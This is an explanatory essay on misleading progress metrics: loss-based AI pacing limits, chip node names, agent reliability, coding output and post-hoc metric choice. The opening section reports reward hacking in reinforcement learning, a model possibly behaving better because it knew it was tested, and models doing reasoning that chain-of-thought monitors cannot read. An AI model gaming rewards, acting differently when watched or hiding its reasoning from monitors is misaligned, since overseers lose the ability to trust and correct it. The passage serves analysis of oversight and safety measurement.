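Pachocki published the figures to propose a way to slow AI development. According to the summary in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), each company would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a particular milestone. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's losses as part of a reply.

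Loss has some advantages for this purpose. It sums up broad ability in one number and doesn't saturate as benchmarks do. It may also signal abilities nobody has tested for yet. Developers can measure it early, before the reinforcement learning that might make a model dangerous.

The warning would be vague. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. A company that agreed to stop at a loss of 0.75 would therefore not know which capabilities further training would produce.

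Loss still has an advantage over the measure lawmakers have used so far. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define frontier models partly by a threshold of $10^{26}$ training operations, which most of the 2026 Claude models did not reach. Kaplan thinks algorithms have improved so much that training computation is a far weaker indicator of a model's ability than loss. He expects a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding the threshold in a single run.

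Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but argues that it would make a bad limit by itself. If AI companies had agreed in early 2025 not to go below a loss of 0.89 on OpenAI's sample, the agreement would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Techkoll reports Kaplan's general point that large-scale reinforcement learning produced big gains in capability and almost no change in loss.

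A limit would also give developers a reason to make their losses look worse, the reverse of the usual way to game a measure. 机器之心 reports several methods from Kaplan's article. Developers normally make smaller and smaller adjustments to a model towards the end of pretraining, which lowers its loss. They could change that schedule without making the model any worse after reinforcement learning. They could add other training objectives, or use a method such as text diffusion that doesn't directly optimise the prediction of the next token. They could also let the format of the test text drift away from that of the training text, so that the model predicts the test text badly.

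Customers don't pay for low pretraining loss, so a company could do any of this almost for free. To get a lower score on a capability index, it would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results, and an auditor would be more likely to catch the lie. Customers' indifference to loss lets it stay flat while products improve, and would also make the limit easy to evade.

Kaplan's strongest objection is that an honest company that could not pretrain a stronger base model would take a smaller, cheaper one and apply much more reinforcement learning. It might even move ordinary next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, where the limit wouldn't apply to it. American carmakers did something comparable under a fixed fuel economy standard. Ivanov estimates that open-weight models would keep improving at about half the usual pace if loss stayed constant. This gives a rough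 idea of how much progress the limit would still allow, but it doesn't account for developers shifting their effort in response.

Kaplan believes the shift could make models less safe. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which models practise. A mistake in how one awards points can teach a model to pursue the points instead of the task, and intensive training strengthens that behaviour. In Anthropic's experience, a stronger base model generalises better from training meant to make it behave well.

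The evidence so far is thin. Anthropic put four models through post-training at about the same time and scored their misaligned behaviour in automated audits, where lower is better. The scores improved with size, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 and 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5 to 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan concedes that this is preliminary, because Fable 5.2 was also the most aware that it was being tested and may have adjusted its behaviour. The comparison is also between small and large base models with similar post-training, so it doesn't directly test the feared result of a limit, which is small base models with much heavier post-training.

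OpenAI, by contrast, worries that a strong base model may do more of its reasoning where nobody can see it. Developers monitor reasoning models partly by reading their chains of thought, and OpenAI found that models could do more tasks without one as their loss fell. It also reported that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra had become somewhat harder to read. Kaplan accepts the danger and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its chain of thought when asked. He replies that the models used as monitors will also get stronger, which is true but doesn't guarantee that they will keep up.

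The two chief scientists disagree less than it seems, since Pachocki's proposal already included measurements other than loss. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores after post-training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a record of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Both companies have promised to give independent evaluators access like that of employees. They could then look for the tricks with schedules and formats that an outsider reading a published loss would miss.

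A limit of any form would change how people should read later charts. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Longer delays of this kind would flatten part of Anthropic's loss curve for reasons unrelated to what its engineers could build or its customers would buy.

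## Objections: misleading gains and excuses for real slowdowns

The idea that flat headline metrics mislead people into pessimism faces two objections. A headline metric that doesn't track the technology can also hide a slowdown or exaggerate progress. And almost any plateau is easy to excuse, because some attribute of the product is usually still improving.

### Process names that kept shrinking

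Chip makers call each generation of manufacturing technology a *process node* and name it after a length, such as 5 nanometres. Samuel Moore explains in *The Node Is Nonsense* that, until the mid-1990s, this was roughly the length of a transistor's gate and also the half-pitch, which is half the distance from the start of one metal wire to the start of the next. Each generation shrank both by about 30 percent, which halved the area of a transistor ($0.7^2 = 0.49$) and doubled the number that fit on a chip.

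Makers then began to shrink gates faster than wires. Chips from the 130-nanometre node had 70-nanometre gates, so for a while the name understated how small the gates had become. By 2011 the name overstated how small the features were, as Intel's 22-nanometre chips had 26-nanometre gates and a half-pitch of 40 nanometres. For the 5-nanometre node, the industry's roadmap gave a distance of 36 nanometres between wires, which makes the half-pitch 18. The roadmap's editors complained that the industry had barely reached an 18-nanometre generation. According to EDACafe (2020), they explained that marketing pressure in the 1990s had pushed companies towards more aggressive names.

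Intel (2021) acknowledged that node names stopped matching gate length in 1997, and introduced new names in the same announcement. It renamed one process from "10nm Enhanced SuperFin" to "Intel 7" when, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel Process Roadmap Through 2025*, the process was already in volume production. The change aligned Intel's naming with its competitors', which probably made companies easier to compare. But a chart of Intel's node numbers would have shown a large step for a process that offered 10 to 15 percent more performance per watt than the one before.

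Gwennap's *Nanometer Nonsense* describes a less defensible case. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC claimed to have started 4-nanometre production in late 2021, two quarters ahead of plan, which let it match its competitor Samsung. The analysis firm TechInsights examined the first such chip and found that its critical dimensions were exactly those of TSMC's 5-nanometre products. Samsung did much the same with a Qualcomm processor, so that buyers of a Galaxy phone wouldn't prefer the version with a "4-nanometre" chip to the one with a "5-nanometre" chip.

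If the names were still lengths, going from 5 to 4 would multiply the number of transistors in a given area by $(5/4)^2$, or 1.56. The table compares such figures with what Gwennap, TSMC and Tom's Hardware report.

| Step | Density gain if names were lengths | Reported density gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 4 nm, relabelled | 1.56 | none |
| 5 to 4 nm, new process | 1.56 | about 1.11 |
| 5 to 3 nm | 2.78 | about 1.6 |
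| 3 to 2 nm | 2.25 | up to 1.2 |

The last two reported gains are for logic circuits alone, and TSMC reported the one from 5 to 3. Gwennap thinks manufacturers relabelled old processes because that was easier than admitting how little progress they were making. The numbers in the names kept falling at roughly the old pace while density gains shrank, so a reader who followed only the names would have missed the slowdown.

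Moore objects to the names for nearly the opposite reason. One nanometre is about the width of five silicon atoms, so the numbers in the names seem close to their limit, though engineers can still stack transistors in layers. The same names therefore exaggerate past progress and encourage the false claim that future progress will stall.

Clock rate could mislead in the optimistic direction too, since a deep enough pipeline raises it while lowering performance.

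### Accurate agents that fail unpredictably

An AI *agent* carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or an airline's booking system. Developers usually report its accuracy, the share of tasks it completes in a single run. A business that wants to leave an agent unattended also needs to know whether the agent would succeed at the same task again and whether it can detect its own failures.

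Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested these qualities in 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench five times each. They also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was in its answer.

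From these runs they calculated twelve measures in four groups. Consistency covers whether repeated runs end the same way, follow similar steps and cost similar amounts. If an agent succeeds in a fraction $\hat p$ of its runs on a task, its outcome consistency on that task is

$$(2\hat p - 1)^2$$

Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Robustness is the share of the agent's accuracy that remains after the changes in wording, format and tools. Predictability is one minus the average of $(c - y)^2$, where $c$ is the agent's stated confidence and $y$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The overall score averages these three groups. Rabanser and colleagues report the fourth group, safety, separately because an average can hide a rare disaster.

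A Princeton team concludes that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. The table compares the least and most accurate agents on the team's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*.

| Measure | Least accurate agent | Most accurate agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.97 |
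| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Telling successes from failures | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The last row gives the chance that an agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing would score 0.5, so neither agent's confidence gave a user much idea of which answers to check. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable.

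The formulas account for some of this pattern. An agent that always fails a task gets a perfect consistency score of 1. A better agent that succeeds four times out of five scores only 0.36, though any customer would prefer it. The predictability score, by contrast, can rise just because accuracy does. If an agent claimed 90 percent confidence in everything, its score would rise from 0.32 to 0.83 as its accuracy went from the lowest in the table to the highest. The overall score is therefore a poor guide to how much reliability improved. The row on telling successes from failures is better evidence for the objection, although newer models have made some progress on it in the customer-service tasks.

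In their draft, Rabanser and colleagues used a formula that gave zero for outcome consistency on any task where the five runs disagreed at all. They corrected it after four readers pointed out the mistake. They also found that agents could look up GAIA's answers, in some cases from copies posted online, and blocked those lookups before the final tests.

In *New Paper*, a post about the draft, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan give reasons why they could be wrong. Reliability can improve more slowly than accuracy and still improve quickly, and a straight line through their data would reach perfect reliability in three years. They don't expect that, because they think each tenfold cut in unreliability will be about as hard as the last. They estimate that an agent working alone where mistakes have serious consequences needs to be right 99.9 to 99.999 percent of the time before the pattern of its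 failures stops mattering. A programmer who reviews every suggestion can use a much less accurate agent.

### More code than software

Even if an agent does its task well, the people who use it may not produce much more in the end. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where many programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same calendar week a year earlier, then compared how the two changed afterwards. Drawing matches from the previous year avoids comparing adopters with people who might have been using AI elsewhere.

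Developers record each batch of changes as a *commit*. Tools that complete lines of code as developers type raised the number of commits by about 40 percent. Adding agents that work alongside developers brought the increase to 140 percent, and adding unsupervised agents brought it to 180 percent. Developers who had adopted all three wrote 17.3 times as many lines of code and worked on 1.5 times as many projects, but published only 1.3 times as many releases, the packaged versions that people can install.

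Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing code. In their model, output at each stage combines what came from the stage before with human effort, and their data imply an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. If the two count equally and both start at 1, multiplying the incoming code by $x$ while human effort stays the same gives an output of

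$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}x^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{-1/3}$$

Doubling the code raises output by 21 percent. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26 percent, because reviewers would be the bottleneck. This example assumes equal shares, but any split has a ceiling.

A release can contain one small fix or a year's work, so counting releases might miss an increase in their size or quality. Demirer and colleagues partly addressed this by looking at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps had grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not. Either the extra apps were poor or people hadn't found them yet, and the data can't show which. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where much of the benefit may lie. Still, measuring AI's effect on programming by commits, let alone by lines of code, would have greatly overestimated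 the increase in software reaching the public.

### Choosing the attribute afterwards

The objection about excuses is harder to answer because it applies to the whole method of looking beyond the headline metric. Intel pointed to its extra cores when clock rates stopped rising, and a defender of aviation could point to fuel efficiency when aircraft speeds stopped rising. If people can look for an improving attribute after seeing that the headline number is flat, they can explain any plateau by saying that effort moved elsewhere, even when engineers had run out of ideas.

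Chance alone gives a determined searcher good odds. Take a technology that really has stalled, and let each of its attributes have a one-in-ten chance of looking better after five years through luck or measurement error. With $k$ independent attributes, the chance that at least one appears to have improved is

$$1 - 0.9^k$$

That is 65 percent for ten attributes and 88 percent for twenty. In practice the searcher's chances are higher, because a firm that stays in business will have made a real improvement to something, even if only a quieter hinge. Pessimists can also search until they find an attribute that has stayed flat.

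Chip engineers' attempts to replace the node number show how much a preferred conclusion can influence the choice of metric. Moore reports that a group of prominent academics met at Berkeley in June 2019, worried that good students were avoiding a field whose numbers seemed to be running out. They decided that the new metric should rise with progress and have no natural endpoint. Their proposal combines the density of logic, of memory and of the connections between them. All three are worth measuring, and the group had data showing that they had grown together for decades. But the metric is weak evidence that progress will continue indefinitely, because the group chose it partly for having no endpoint.

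Paolo Gargini, who chairs the industry roadmap, instead proposed a metric based on the distance between gates, the distance between wires and the number of transistor layers. He estimated that the two distances would stop shrinking around 2029, after which only extra layers could raise density. An executive at GlobalFoundries, which had given up on 7-nanometre chips in 2018, doubted that the industry needed a new metric.

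### Naming the measure in advance

The obvious safeguard is to choose the replacement measure before seeing its results. Rabanser and colleagues chose their metrics before running any experiments, so that their expectation of slow progress could not influence the selection. This prevents the worst abuse, but the team could still have guessed which measures would look bad, because people had complained about unreliable agents for years. They also had discretion over how to combine the results, and their overall score excludes safety, where recent models improved markedly.

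Nobody can register a measure in advance for a plateau that has already happened, but it helps if someone was recording the attribute before the argument began. The case for American cars meets this condition because the EPA had been collecting data on weight and horsepower since 1975.

The case against an AI wall rests partly on measures chosen after the gains they record. METR first published its time horizons in March 2025, when reasoning models had already begun to improve, and it measured the older models in retrospect. People who write new benchmarks also tend to set questions that separate the latest models, so their tests favour whatever developers have been working on. Growth in time horizons after March 2025 is therefore better evidence than earlier growth.

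### Asking who paid

We can also require a defender to show that the producer earned money from the attribute. Airlines turned down Boeing's faster Sonic Cruiser and bought the more economical 787, so fuel use was a real objective. A quieter hinge would fail this test unless the maker could charge more for it or sell more units.

Payment is still imperfect evidence, since buyers may pay for the headline number itself. They paid for megahertz when processors were sold on clock speed, and Qualcomm and Samsung evidently expected phone buyers to pay for smaller nanometre figures. Revenue can also rise because competition has weakened. Flamm found that chip prices had begun to fall more slowly while Intel was raising its margins, and Intel's revenue alone would not have shown that slowdown.

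Payment also does not show why the producer changed direction. OpenAI earned money from reasoning models after disappointing pretraining runs, but it would have done so whether it changed course by choice or because it was stuck. The cost of raising the old number is better evidence of the reason.

### Two weightings of one history

Users' own valuations seem the right standard for how much each improvement is worth, but users value the same improvement differently. In the lantern example, one maker might hold brightness at 400 lumens for ten years while improving running time and durability.

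| Year | Hours per charge | Years before it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 20 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 24 | 6.6 |

In the first five years, running time doubled and durability rose by 10 percent. In the next five, running time rose by 20 percent and durability by 50 percent. To combine them, give running time a weight $w$ and durability the remaining $1 - w$, and multiply the two growth factors after raising each to the power of its weight:

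$$G = (\text{growth in hours})^{w} \times (\text{growth in durability})^{1-w}$$

A hiker who goes a week at a time without a socket might give running time a weight of three quarters, while a campsite that rents out lanterns and recharges them every morning might give that weight to durability.

| | Improvement, years 0–5 | Improvement, years 5–10 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiker ($w = 0.75$) | 72% | 27% | Progress slowed sharply |
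| Campsite ($w = 0.25$) | 28% | 42% | Progress sped up |

Neither is making a mistake, and measuring the lanterns further would not settle the matter. The two periods are equal when $w$ is about 0.38, so progress slowed for anyone who gives running time more weight than that. Publishing the break-even weight lets readers apply their own values and makes it harder for a writer to quietly pick a convenient weighting. If every attribute had grown more slowly in the second period, progress would have slowed under any positive weights.

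Surveys or prices could give an average weight for all buyers, but the average would change with the mix of customers. It might also change as the product improves, since an extra hour is worth less on a lantern that already lasts all weekend.

TSMC's recent processes give a similarly mixed result, with density gains shrinking much more than power savings. The step from 5 to 3 nanometres raised logic density by about 60 percent and cut power by just over 30 percent. Tom's Hardware reports that the 2-nanometre process, which entered volume production in late 2025, raises logic density by up to 20 percent over the 3-nanometre one and uses 25 to 30 percent less power at the same speed. The density gain is only 15 percent for a mixed chip, which TSMC defined in an earlier presentation as half logic, 30 percent memory and 20 percent analogue circuits, according to AnandTech's *TSMC Details 3nm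 Evolution*.

The earlier step took roughly three years and the later one about two. Annual growth in logic density therefore fell from about 17 percent to about 10 percent, while the annual saving in power rose from around 11 percent to between 13 and 16 percent. These figures come from the manufacturer and the dates are approximate, but the contrast is large enough to matter to customers. Progress has slowed for a company that needs more transistors on each chip, but not for one that needs its phones to last all day on a battery.
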